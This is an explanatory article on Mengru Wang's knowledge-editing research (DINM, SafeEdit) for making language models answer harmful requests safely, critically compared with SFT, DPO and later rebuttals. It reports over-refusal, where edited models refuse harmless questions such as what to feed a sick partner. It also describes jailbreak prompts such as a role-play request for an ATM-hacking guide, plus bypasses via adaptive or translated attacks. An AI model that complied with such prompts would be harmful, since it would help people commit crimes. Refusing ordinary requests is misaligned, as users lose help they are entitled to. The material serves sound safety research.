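# Mengru Wang on Knowledge Editing as an AI Safety Tool: Promise and Limits

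## Who is Mengru Wang, and why edit a model to make it safer?

Mengru Wang is a researcher in natural language processing at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. She studies how large language models store knowledge and how people can change it after training. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that a developer can get a model to answer harmful requests safely by using a single example to alter a small part of it, without another round of large-scale training. Their technique, knowledge editing, began as a way to correct facts. It changes a trained model's behavior on a chosen subject through a small, targeted intervention, usually in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. Wang's group and outside critics have since tested in several ways whether knowledge editing can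 also make models safer.

### Her group and her record

Wang belongs to ZJUNLP, a Zhejiang University group that works on large language models and on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a city and the country it lies in. Two senior members, Huajun Chen and Ningyu Zhang, appear on most of her papers. Chen is a full professor of computer science and the leading founder of OpenKG, an open community for Chinese knowledge graphs. Zhang is an associate professor who leads the group's work on knowledge graphs and language technology, according to a profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. On the detoxification paper, Wang is first author and Chen and Zhang are joint corresponding authors. The group's background probably explains some of its vocabulary. Its members had spent years correcting and extending stores of facts, and they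 came to treat the language model as another such store and unsafe behavior as something to correct in the same way.

The group's work from around that time reflects this step. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey Wang co-wrote, came out in January 2024 and listed trustworthy AI among the applications of editing. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* followed in March. Wang also worked on EasyEdit, a software toolkit that brings the main editing methods into one framework. *人工智能学院科研团队情况介绍表*, a profile of a research team in Zhejiang University's school of artificial intelligence, lists EasyEdit among the group's main results and describes it as a way to control the behavior of large models as well as their knowledge.

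The ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists fourteen papers from 2022 to 2026 on its author page *Mengru Wang*. All have several authors, and Chen and Zhang are on nine each. Wang is first author of four. The earliest is about relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a sentence are related. The other three are the detoxification paper, a 2024 survey of how language models store and use knowledge, and a 2025 paper on steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs without changing its weights. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before any training, what unintended behavior a dataset will produce. That paper lists her at both Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore.

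Wang's profile on Underline describes her as a student at Zhejiang University and lists seven presentations, with topic labels such as "safety" and "detoxify". Her talks add little to the papers, and the profile sets out no further position. The case for editing as a safety tool therefore comes from a team: ten people from Zhejiang University, Ant Group, the National University of Singapore, Westlake University and Microsoft Research Asia wrote the paper that Wang and colleagues published at the association's annual meeting in Bangkok in August 2024.

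### What an edit changes, and what safety training changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token at a time. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector.

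*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic of the feed-forward block in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The block consists mainly of two matrices, or tables of weights. The first holds 4,096 patterns called keys. The block compares the incoming vector x with each key k and turns the comparison into a strength, m = σ(x·k), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second matrix holds one value vector v for each key. The block's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its strength: m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … Each value vector makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely. Because the input determines which stored values the block uses, many researchers treat the block as a kind of memory. The best-known editing methods change the second matrix.

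Ordinary safety training has no such fixed address. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model examples of good answers, refusals among them, and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs, a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and minimizes the quantity

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

averaged over the pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. P is the probability of the better answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and N is the same ratio for the worse answer. The quantity falls as P grows relative to N, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Both methods usually adjust weights throughout the model, and both need data. For their one small model Lee and colleagues prepared 24,576 pairs, of which training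 had used about 6,000 by the time it stopped improving.

Models trained with SFT or DPO refuse many harmful requests when a user states them plainly. Users who want an answer anyway wrap the request in an attack prompt, which is text meant to get the model to comply. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. The prompt tells the model to be a happy assistant, requests a step-by-step plan, asks how to hack an ATM, and ends with the first excited words of a reply, so that the model would naturally continue by writing the guide. A safe answer declines and explains that the act is illegal and unethical. "Detoxification" in this literature means getting safe answers to harmful requests of any kind, whereas Lee and colleagues use "toxicity" in the older, narrower sense of offensive language.

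### Editing a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), is the standard example of a factual editor. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to another type of model, describes the procedure using the unfinished sentence "Emmanuel Macron is the President of". A model should complete it with "France", but the experimenter wants it to say "England". Experimenters prefer false targets because a model that gives one afterwards must have got it from the edit.

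The editor first needs a layer. In the original method the experimenter garbles the name in the input, restores the model's internal states piece by piece, and looks for the places where the right answer comes back. ROME then takes the vector that enters the second feed-forward matrix of that layer at the last token of the subject, "Macron", and treats it as a key, k*. Next it searches for a value, v*, that would make the model say "England" if the matrix produced it at that point. Finally it adds a correction Δ to the matrix W so that

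(W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

The correction has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. It can therefore shift the output in only one direction, and the shift is large only when the input lines up with that row. A related method, MEMIT, extends the idea to many facts at once.

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests, which *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) defines. Reliability means that the edit worked, so the model now completes the sentence with "England". Generalization means that the edit carries over to other wordings of the same fact, so the answer should also change when someone asks which country has Macron as its president. Specificity, or locality, means that everything else stays the same, including what the model says about the chancellor of Germany.

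Factual editors pass these tests unevenly. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), a study from Wang's group, added a harder test called portability, which includes whether a model can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning. Most methods struggled with that step, though ROME and MEMIT scored above 50 percent. Most also changed a relation in one direction only. The original ROME paper reports the same limit. The statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's icon and the statement that Seattle's icon is the Space Needle need separate edits, though a person would call them one fact. An edit that can miss the reversed form of a single fact may also fail to cover a whole class of requests.

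### Why a harmful request is a different target

ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, which is hard to identify in the ATM request. "ATM" is a candidate, but the word also appears in many innocent questions, and the happy assistant is only framing. The harm lies in the request as a whole. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for a new method. They argue that attack prompts are often too complex to have a clear subject, and that the harm in a response comes from its meaning in context rather than from any particular word. Dong and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of editing for safety, agree. They say most editors target discrete factual associations, which makes ROME and MEMIT unsuitable for detoxification as they stand.

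The method can be extended somewhat beyond text with a subject like Macron. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgments, using EasyEdit's default layer instead of searching for one, and took the last token of the phrase that describes the action. That phrase is short, and the experimenter knows in advance where it is. A request that runs over several sentences, with a role to play, a format to follow and a question in the middle, has no such phrase.

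The target of a safety edit also poses a difficulty. The Macron edit has a one-word target, while a refusal is a passage of text that can be worded in countless ways. *AnyEdit* (2025) treats long and unstructured text as a weakness of existing editors even when the content is purely informative, so the problem is not specific to safety.

The tests also mean something different when an edit targets behavior. Different wordings of a factual question all call for the same answer, and there is little dispute about which wordings count. For behavior, someone has to decide which requests the edit should cover. An edit made with the ATM request should presumably hold when the attack prompt changes. For detoxification, it should also hold for a question about making a weapon, which demands far more than handling paraphrases. Locality is also harder to judge, because a question about how banks protect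 their cash machines shares most of its vocabulary with the question the edit is meant to block.

Wang and colleagues developed a method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), that does not rely on a subject. It compares the model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, then edits the layer where those states differ most. They built a benchmark, SafeEdit, to test it.

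### The case for editing

The argument starts from a worry that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. A model learns how cash machines work, and how people have broken into them, during its initial training on a huge body of text. SFT and DPO come later and adjust which answers it gives. The DPO formula compares a better answer with a worse one but has no term for the weights that would have produced the worse one, so any internal change that shifts the balance on the training prompts will satisfy it. If the harmful capability remains, an attacker only needs a wording that the training did not cover, and training cannot cover every wording. Lee and colleagues gave this worry some support when they found that DPO taught GPT-2 to bypass its toxic weights but left them in place. Wang and colleagues cite that research as the inspiration for their own study of the insides of larger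 models.

Suppose that harmful answers of many kinds depend on the same small set of weights. A developer who found and changed those weights would be altering something every attack relies on, whatever its wording, and would not need to anticipate each disguise. Editing would then be more than a less expensive substitute for safety training. This idea involves three claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

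The simplest argument for editing is efficiency. Editing should need only one harmful request, with a safe and an unsafe answer, and a few steps of adjustment to do what DPO does with a large collection of pairs. But it is more efficient only if one edit works for many requests. Dong and colleagues limited their tests to 100 items because editing handles one instance at a time, which requires a lot of computation in total. A developer who needed a new edit for every request would soon lose the advantage.

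Another requirement is locality, which means that the edited model should still answer ordinary questions as well and as fluently as before, and should not start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The small size of the edit is a reason to expect locality but does not guarantee it, because text on every subject passes through the same layers and changing a few shared weights can have wide effects.

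Robustness is the claim that matters most for safety. After an edit made with one request, the model should also respond safely to attack prompts and harmful questions not used in the edit. This assumes that different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. If they depend on different parts of the model, an edit made with a single example cannot fix them all. Robustness is also in tension with locality, because the more requests an edit affects, the more likely it is that some of them are harmless.

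## How does her editing method work, and what did the first tests show?

A fair test of robustness has to judge an edit on requests other than the one used to make it. Earlier datasets were unsuitable for this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they covered only a few kinds of harm and left out attack prompts. The team tested DINM and several older methods on SafeEdit, which covers more kinds of harm and includes attack prompts.

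### The SafeEdit benchmark

SafeEdit starts from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts, some of which the team took from earlier security research. The team combined questions with attack prompts to make adversarial inputs, then paired each input with an unsafe answer and a safe one. The unsafe answer came from giving the whole adversarial input to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the safe answer came from giving only the question to GPT-4. After quality control, 1,350 of these cases went into the test set.

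One of the questions is about stolen art. Suppose a developer edits a model using this question inside a particular attack prompt. SafeEdit then scores the edited model on five kinds of input:

| Measure | What the edited model receives |
|---|---|
| Defense success | The stolen-art question in the same attack prompt |
| Generalization: question only | The stolen-art question with no attack prompt |
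| Generalization: new attack | The stolen-art question in a different attack prompt |
| Generalization: new question | A different harmful question in the same attack prompt |
| Generalization: new attack and new question | A different harmful question in a different attack prompt |

The measures help show what the model has learned from the edit. A model that refuses the stolen-art question in every attack prompt, but still explains how to hack an ATM, has learned to avoid a topic. A model that refuses everything inside the original attack prompt may only have learned to recognize that prompt. Neither shortcut would work on a new question in a new attack prompt, so that test comes closest to what a developer wants to know.

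Each score is the percentage of replies that a classifier C labels safe:

score = (100/N) × the number of inputs x for which C(f(x)) = safe,

where f is the edited model and N is the number of inputs. The team trained the classifier itself, and it is right about 97 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a weak method from a strong one, but it blurs differences near the top of the scale. If the classifier erred equally often on safe and unsafe replies, a perfectly safe model would score only about 97.

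SafeEdit also checks for side effects by measuring the fluency of the replies and the model's performance on question answering and summarization. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), which proposes a rival editing method, criticizes these checks as too narrow because they leave out instruction following. A model can still answer trivia correctly while refusing ordinary requests to write or plan something, and the original tests would probably miss this.

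### How DINM makes an edit

DINM is named after intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring, in which a medical team tracks a patient's nerve signals during surgery to avoid damaging the nerves. DINM similarly involves examining the inside of the model before changing it. It requires one adversarial input X, a safe answer S and an unsafe answer U.

The procedure begins with a search for a layer. The developer runs the model on X followed by S, then on X followed by U, and records the hidden states, which are the vectors each layer passes on to the next. DINM picks the layer ℓ where the two sets of vectors lie furthest apart:

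ℓ* = the layer ℓ that maximizes ‖h_ℓ(X, S) − h_ℓ(X, U)‖.

Here h_ℓ stands for the hidden states at layer ℓ, and the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance.

The team tried this on two models from 2023 with about 7 billion weights each: Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model without it. On LLaMA2, the search selected layer 29 of 32 in 1,147 of the 1,350 test cases, layer 30 in 182 and layer 32 in 21. On Mistral, it selected the final layer every time. Wang and colleagues suggest this concentration explains why an edit for one kind of harm also helps with others, since different harmful requests tend to trigger the same region.

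DINM then freezes the whole model except for the second feed-forward matrix of the chosen layer, which the team calls the toxic region. In LLaMA2 that matrix has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million weights, which is less than 1 percent of the model. The developer adjusts these weights with ten steps of gradient descent. Each step moves them slightly in the direction that reduces

L = c·L_edit + L_keep.

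The first term is L_edit = −log P(S | X), where P(S | X) is the probability that the model gives the safe answer after the attack. The term shrinks as that answer becomes more likely. The second term penalizes changes to unrelated behavior. It uses one general-knowledge question with its answer, and it grows as the edited model's predictions for that answer diverge from the original model's. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

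DINM uses the unsafe answer U only to choose the layer, so U does not appear in this formula. After that choice, the edit amounts to SFT on a single example, confined to one matrix and stopped after ten steps. L does not directly penalize whatever made the harmful answer possible, and the team argues that ordinary safety training has the same gap. Only experiments can show whether the edit still removes harmful behavior.

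DINM's change is also less restricted than ROME's rank-one correction, because gradient steps on a whole passage can shift the matrix's output in many directions. DINM changes few weights, but it uses a single question and answer to represent all the behavior that should stay the same.

In the final step, DINM appends a fixed sentence about safety to every query the edited model receives. The sentence works like any other instruction in a prompt and doesn't change the weights, but its contribution is large.

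### The first scores

In the main experiment, the team edited the original model with one test case, scored the result, and restored the original before moving to the next case. Averaged over the four kinds of generalization, LLaMA2's score rose from 43.51 percent before editing to 86.74 percent after. Mistral's rose from 47.30 to 96.84 percent, about as high as a classifier with 97 percent accuracy can reliably measure.

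The team also tested older editing methods on the same benchmark, and DINM generalized better. One of them, FT-L, fine-tunes the feed-forward weights of a single layer that the developer chooses in advance. Another, MEND, trains a small helper network to convert the gradient from one example into a weight change. Neither method searches for the layer where a safe and an unsafe answer diverge.

Wang and colleagues also report averages of 88.59 for LLaMA2 and 96.55 for Mistral in their ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. These averages cover the same edits but include defense success as a fifth score. They imply that defense success was about 96 percent on LLaMA2 and 95 percent on Mistral. On Mistral, the edit therefore worked slightly better on average for new inputs than for the exact text used to make it. This is probably partly because the generalization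 tests include plain harmful questions with no attack prompt.

In the hardest case, new questions in new attack prompts, the edited LLaMA2 answered safely 77.54 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 90 percent on the other three kinds of generalization. The edited Mistral answered safely 93.59 percent of the time. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently, five tries would get at least one unsafe answer from LLaMA2 about 72 percent of the time, and from Mistral about 28 percent. These figures are probably too high, because a model that resists one attack on a question is more likely to resist the next. Still, a model with a high average safety score can leave a persistent user with a good chance of getting an unsafe answer.

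### Comparison with SFT and DPO

The main experiment cannot be used to compare editing with ordinary safety training, because it produced a new edited model for each test case, whereas SFT and DPO use a large collection of examples to train one model that has to handle everything. The team therefore prepared a separate test set, SafeEdit-test-ALL, to test a single edited model on the same inputs as a single trained one.

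NLPCC (2024), a Chinese conference on natural language processing, used this test set in a public competition on making LLaMA2-7B-Chat safer. Wang was a contact for the competition, so the reference scores that the organizers published are not an independent replication. They do put the methods side by side:

| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Safe on new harmful questions, no attack (%) | Safe on new questions in new attacks (%) | Fluency |
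|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.44 | 47.41 | 6.16 |
| SFT | 91.85 | 70.74 | 3.27 |
| DPO | 91.11 | 77.28 | 3.59 |
| DINM | 93.33 | 86.05 | 5.87 |

On undisguised questions, the original model was already fairly safe, and all three methods brought it to a similar level. DINM's advantage was almost entirely in resisting attacks, where it scored nearly 9 points above DPO and 15 above SFT. Its replies also stayed close to the original model's in fluency. SFT and DPO scored much lower on fluency, possibly because their text was repetitive or because their refusals were short and uniform. Either would lower the score, which is based on the variety of word sequences. On an overall average that includes fluency and five ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, DINM scored 47.23, DPO 46.31 and SFT 45.96.

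DINM's lead depends on which example the developer chooses. Using different single examples to edit LLaMA2, Wang and colleagues got average safety scores from 84.32 to 92.84. That 8.5-point spread is wider than DINM's lead over DPO in the NLPCC figures, which is about 5.5 points averaged across the two safety columns. A developer who picks a poor example might do no better than DPO. The competition organizers supplied three examples for editing, and a developer could similarly try several and keep the best result, though this would take some extra work and a validation set.

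The published figures for DINM's average on LLaMA2 also vary. The paper gives 92.20 in one place and 88.23 in another, and the competition scores give an average of 89.69. All three are within the range produced by changing the example, so different examples may explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few points between DINM and another method means little.

DINM's savings in memory and computation are easier to establish. A developer who fine-tunes a whole 7-billion-parameter model with Adam, the usual optimizer, has to keep a gradient and two running averages in memory for every weight. DINM needs them for only about 45 million weights in LLaMA2. Because the chosen layer is close to the output, DINM also only has to calculate gradients back through the last few layers. DPO normally also has to compare the model with a copy of the original throughout training.

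### How much comes from the added sentence

DINM combines an edit with an instruction, so its scores do not measure the edit alone. The ablations separate the two. For new questions in new attack prompts, the percentages of safe replies were:

| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence only | 55.33 | 74.81 |
| Edit only | 52.17 | 60.60 |
| Both | 77.54 | 93.59 |

The sentence alone did better than the edit alone on both models, only slightly on LLaMA2 but by 14 points on Mistral. Adding the edit to the sentence raised the score by a further 22 points on LLaMA2 and 19 on Mistral. Wang and colleagues stress this gain and report that using the sentence without the edit also lowered general performance. But the results support a narrower conclusion than "editing makes the model safe", because much of the protection against unfamiliar attacks depends on using the edit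 and the sentence together.

If FT-L, MEND, SFT and DPO were tested without the sentence, part of DINM's lead over them comes from the sentence, and a fair comparison would append it for every method. Wang and colleagues treat the sentence as a component of DINM. The NLPCC organizers describe SFT as fine-tuning the entire model and DINM as an edit made with one example, but they don't mention the sentence for either, so it is unclear which models in their table received it. On the hardest test, the sentence alone improved results more than the edit alone, so it could plausibly account for DINM's 9-point lead over DPO.

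It also matters who runs the model. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet can add the sentence to every query without the user seeing it. But anyone can download LLaMA2 or Mistral and run a private copy without the sentence. Editing is appealing because the changed weights stay with the model in every copy. Without the added sentence, those weights gave safe answers to 52 percent of the hardest inputs on LLaMA2 and 61 percent on Mistral.

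### Whether the choice of layer matters

DINM's other distinctive component is its search for the layer to edit. To test this step, Wang and colleagues edited a random layer instead of the chosen one. The average over all five safety measures fell from 96.55 to 67.88 on Mistral and from 88.59 to 80.26 on LLaMA2. They conclude that locating the toxic region plays a significant role, and that removing this step does more damage than removing any other part of the edit.

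The drop on Mistral overstates the benefit of the search. The score for the "random" layer is identical to the score the team reports for layer 1, the furthest from the final layer, which DINM chooses. Layers 15 and 31 did better, scoring 76.73 and 77.57. The final layer beats layer 31 by about 19 points, rather than 29, which is still a considerable benefit. Since layer 31 is next to the last, this gap also counts against the idea that any layer near the output would do.

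The evidence for the search itself is less clear. On Mistral, the search picked the final layer in all 1,350 cases, so always editing the final layer would have produced the same edits. On LLaMA2, always choosing layer 29 would have matched the search 85 percent of the time. The experiments show that some layers are better places to edit than others, but not that the distance between hidden states identifies a layer because that layer is responsible for harm.

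The distance might peak late in the model for more ordinary reasons. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so vectors tend to grow as they move through the layers, and the gap between any two texts can grow with them. The two answers are also likely to differ in tone, length and layout as well as safety, because GPT-4 wrote one in response to a plain question and text-davinci-003 wrote the other in response to an attack that may have asked for a certain role or format. A useful control would measure the same distance between two harmless answers written in different styles. If that distance also peaked at layer 29 of LLaMA2 and at the final layer of Mistral, the name "toxic region" would be misleading, even though editing there is effective.

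### Attacks that do not adapt

All the attack prompts in these tests were fixed texts. A "new" attack was one that the edit had not used, but it came from the same pool of 48 that the team had collected beforehand, and nobody had designed it to defeat DINM. Someone attacking a real system can watch how the edited model responds and revise the wordings that come closest to working. With a downloaded model, the attacker can also use the weights to search for text that makes a harmful reply more likely. SafeEdit measures resistance to known attacks, which is useful because many users copy attack prompts from one another, but a high score doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker who adapts.

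In the later paper *WALKSAFE*, Pan, Tian and colleagues argue that prompt engineering relies on handcrafted templates and model editing on targeted changes, which limits how well either generalizes to unseen harmful scenarios. They return to further training on diverse data. Both criticisms apply to DINM, which combines a fixed prompt with a targeted edit. The 2024 results partly address them, because DINM also worked on questions and attack prompts that the edit had not used, but those inputs came from the same benchmark as the example used for the edit.

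## Does the edit remove harmful behavior, and what does it damage?

The SafeEdit scores show that DINM changes how a model answers. Wang and colleagues also claim that the edit partly erases the source of harmful answers, whereas SFT and DPO leave that source intact and only train the model to avoid it. The difference matters most for a model that anyone can download, since a determined user may be able to restore a harmful ability that remains in the weights.

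### The claim of erasure

The claim builds on the GPT-2 study by Lee and colleagues, who first looked for the weights that promote offensive text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose learned weights form a single vector, to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones using the vectors in GPT-2's last layer. The data came from a public collection of 561,808 labeled comments. The probe was right 94 percent of the time, so its vector roughly matches the direction that represents toxicity inside the model. Lee and colleagues then picked the 128 value vectors in the feed-forward blocks that were closest in direction to the probe's vector. The closest matches promoted swear words and insults.

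DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but small adjustments throughout the model together shifted the input to the blocks. The input then matched the toxic keys less closely, so their values contributed less to the output. Because the vectors were still there, Lee and colleagues could reactivate them and undo the training.

Wang and colleagues repeated this analysis on Mistral. They trained a probe p on comments from the same source and scored each vector v in the toxic region by its cosine similarity to the probe,

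cos(v, p) = (v·p) / (‖v‖ ‖p‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average served as a measure of the region's toxicity. The team also ran 1,350 adversarial inputs through the model to see how far the activations entering the region had shifted. After SFT and DPO, the toxicity had hardly moved and the activations had shifted a good deal. After DINM, the toxicity was 2.72 percent lower and the activations had not shifted at all.

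The zero shift follows from how DINM works. The edited matrix W turns an input a into an output aW, and DINM freezes all the weights that produce a, so a cannot change on the same prompt. SFT and DPO also adjust weights that come before W, which makes some shift almost inevitable. The contrast reflects which weights each method changes, and it would appear even if DINM had erased nothing.

The 2.72 percent reduction is small beside a generalization score of nearly 97 percent on Mistral. A slight change in the right weights may have a large effect, or the edit may mainly make refusal more likely, which is what it is optimized to do, and leave the harmful ability largely in place. The probe can't show which explanation is right, partly because it was trained on rude comments. A polite guide to selling stolen art contains no offensive language, so an edit could remove the ability to write one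 without changing the probe's score. Wang and colleagues call their account of the mechanism "hypothetical" and acknowledge that their data and methods may limit it.

A more direct test would be trying to restore the behavior, for instance by briefly training the edited model on harmful answers. If the model relearned them as fast as a DPO-trained model does, "erasure" would be the wrong word. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

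Later work also complicates the account of DPO that the comparison relies on. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, examined four models, among them GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with a toxicity probe and set their activations to post-DPO levels. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect, but it reproduced 24 percent on GPT-2, 16.5 percent on Mistral and about 3 percent or less on the other two. The rest came from tiny changes across all the feed-forward neurons, with a little more than half moving away from toxicity and the others toward it.

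This result supports one part of Wang's argument and casts doubt on another. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, which supports the worry that motivated editing. But if the difference between a toxic and a non-toxic model is spread across the whole network, it is harder to believe that the harm resides in one matrix in one layer. Their study concerns offensive language and does not directly address DINM, whose target is also much larger than 256 vectors. Still, an edit to one matrix could block harmful answers even if that matrix is not their source.

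### Side effects in the original tests

Wang and colleagues checked for damage with a trivia test and a summarization test. The scores for Mistral, including those from their ablations, were:

| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.24 | 16.43 |
| Added sentence only | 40.82 | 13.25 |
| Edit only | 50.63 | 17.61 |
| DINM (edit and sentence) | 47.53 | 13.01 |
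| SFT | 10.25 | 20.59 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 17.48 |

They describe the damage as "relatively minor", and the edit itself caused almost none of it on these two tests. Most of the loss seems to come from the added safety sentence. The losses were smaller on LLaMA2, about two points on each test.

The very poor results for SFT and DPO are probably due in large part to the training data. The team says both methods learned from adversarial inputs paired with safe answers, and a base model trained only to refuse may well start refusing trivia questions too. Developers can counter this by mixing in ordinary questions with helpful answers. On LLaMA2, which had already had safety training, SFT kept the question-answering score at 54.63, DINM at 51.62 and DPO at 50.14.

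The table also shows DINM's best results on trivia. The scores come from a model that the team edited once, using the question about stolen art. When they edited Mistral with two other examples, its question-answering score fell to 44.56 and 36.56. L_keep, the part of the formula meant to protect normal answers, made little difference. Without it, Mistral scored 46.05 instead of 47.53 on question answering, while LLaMA2 scored slightly higher than with it. This is unsurprising, because for the stolen-art edit the term used only one harmless question, about the pros and cons of dulling one's hearing with loud music.

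Wang and colleagues report two kinds of failure that don't show up in the averages. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologized and said that they had no opinions or biases. The team attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to imitate the answer in its one training example. The edited models also repeated themselves. In the published examples, Mistral responds to the attack about stolen art by stating that such sales are illegal and can have severe consequences, then repeats the sentence over and over. The classifier counted this as safe, and it is a refusal of sorts, but a reader would conclude that the model was broken.

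### Refusing harmless requests

An edited model may also refuse or mishandle harmless requests, a problem called over-editing. *Adaptive Detoxification* added a test of instruction following, which SafeEdit lacked, to detect this. The test gives the model the same harmless instructions before and after editing, converts the answers into vectors with a separate language model, and measures how similar they are in meaning. A score near 100 means the edit barely changed the meaning of the answers. Both versions receive the same safety prompt, so a low score reflects the changed weights.

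| DINM on | Similarity on harmless instructions | Question answering, before → after | Average defense generalization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 3.92 | 64.83 → 62.98 | 99.40 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 13.55 | 55.15 → 53.37 | 86.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 66.16 | 59.18 → 59.57 | 73.95 |

Question-answering scores changed by less than two points on every model, so the original tests would have missed nearly all of this. DINM generalized best on the model whose ordinary answers it changed most, as we would expect if much of the generalization came from a tendency to refuse whatever the user asks.

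The published examples suggest that many of the answers with low similarity scores were bad, although a low score alone doesn't prove this, because two good answers to the same request can differ. The edited LLaMA3's response to a question about what to feed a sick girlfriend was an apology and a refusal, followed by a loop of further apologies. The edited LLaMA2's response called a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript "unreasonable". Wang and colleagues had not tested LLaMA3, so some of the damage there may come from settings that did not suit it. This explanation doesn't apply to LLaMA2, which was one of the two models they developed the method on.

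The remedy in *Adaptive Detoxification*, called ToxEdit, is to apply the edit only to prompts that look harmful. The developer copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer and edits only the copy. A small classifier then sends harmful-looking prompts through the edited copy and the rest through the original matrix. It classifies each prompt from the hidden state at the last token, usually at a layer between the tenth and the fifteenth, where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart. Similarity on harmless instructions rose to between 94.62 and 98.02 across the three models, and average defense generalization was about 98 percent. Without the classifier, when every prompt went through the edited matrix, similarity on LLaMA3 fell from 95.36 to 6.71.

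ToxEdit works much better than DINM, but it loses much of the appeal of editing. Its classifier learned from 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts rather than a single example. A version trained on 500 of each, from a different source, still blocked nearly all attacks, but its similarity score was only about 65. When the classifier's training data included no attack prompts, safe answers to new questions in new attacks fell from 98.74 to 74.40 percent. ToxEdit is also closer to a filter with a built-in refusal than to the removal of a harmful ability, because the original weights remain in the model. Anyone with a private copy could send every prompt through those weights.

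### Safe answers that mean nothing

The repeated sentences can also inflate the safety scores, because a classifier that detects harmful content will pass any text that contains none, including gibberish. Dong and colleagues call this false success pseudo-detoxification, and give the example of a model that responds to an attack by writing "Car. Car. Car." They built a detector for severe repetition and used it alongside a safety classifier to test DINM and FT-M (an improved version of the older editor FT-L) on six models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

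In the first experiment, each model was edited with DINM and tested on 50 SafeEdit attacks. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration.

Two details make this less damning than it sounds. The experiment used ten steps at the learning rate (step size) that Wang and colleagues had chosen for LLaMA2, which is fifty times the rate they had used for Mistral. The detector also checks only for repetition, so it can count a looping refusal as a failure, just like a string of meaningless words, even though the refusal is still informative.

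The researchers then varied the learning rate and the number of steps, which answers most of the first objection. On Mistral, high rates eliminated unsafe answers but ruined the text. At low rates, unsafe answers declined slowly while repetition increased, and the improvement leveled off before the model was reliably safe. Results were similar on most other models and with FT-M. Because safer settings tended to make the text less fluent, Dong and colleagues began counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and chose the best settings for each model on that basis. This tuning takes many more examples than the edit itself, which may need only one. For DINM, the number of steps ranged from two on Mistral to fourteen on Llama2-7B, and the best learning rate for Qwen2-7B was ten times the one for Mistral. Even with tuned settings, English results on a different set of test items did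 not match those from the tuning stage.

### Other languages

An edit made in English would be of limited use if a user could get around it by translating the attack. To test this, Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks into eight languages: Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first edited and tested the models in the same language, then edited in English and tested in the others. Qwen2-7B with DINM did well throughout. These are its unsafe answers out of 100, with FT-M for comparison:

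| Language of edit → test | Before editing | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese → Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English → Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

Two human annotators checked these answers and found even fewer unsafe ones after DINM (3, 3 and 2). This is the best evidence that a DINM edit can produce real refusals and that its effect can carry over to another language, but it applies to only one model, Qwen2-7B. On the others, DINM was much weaker, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral-8B less safe. English edits mostly failed to transfer. Nobody has explained why Qwen2-7B is different, and DINM was less successful on Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family. A developer would have to test DINM on each new model to find out whether it works.

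### More than one edit

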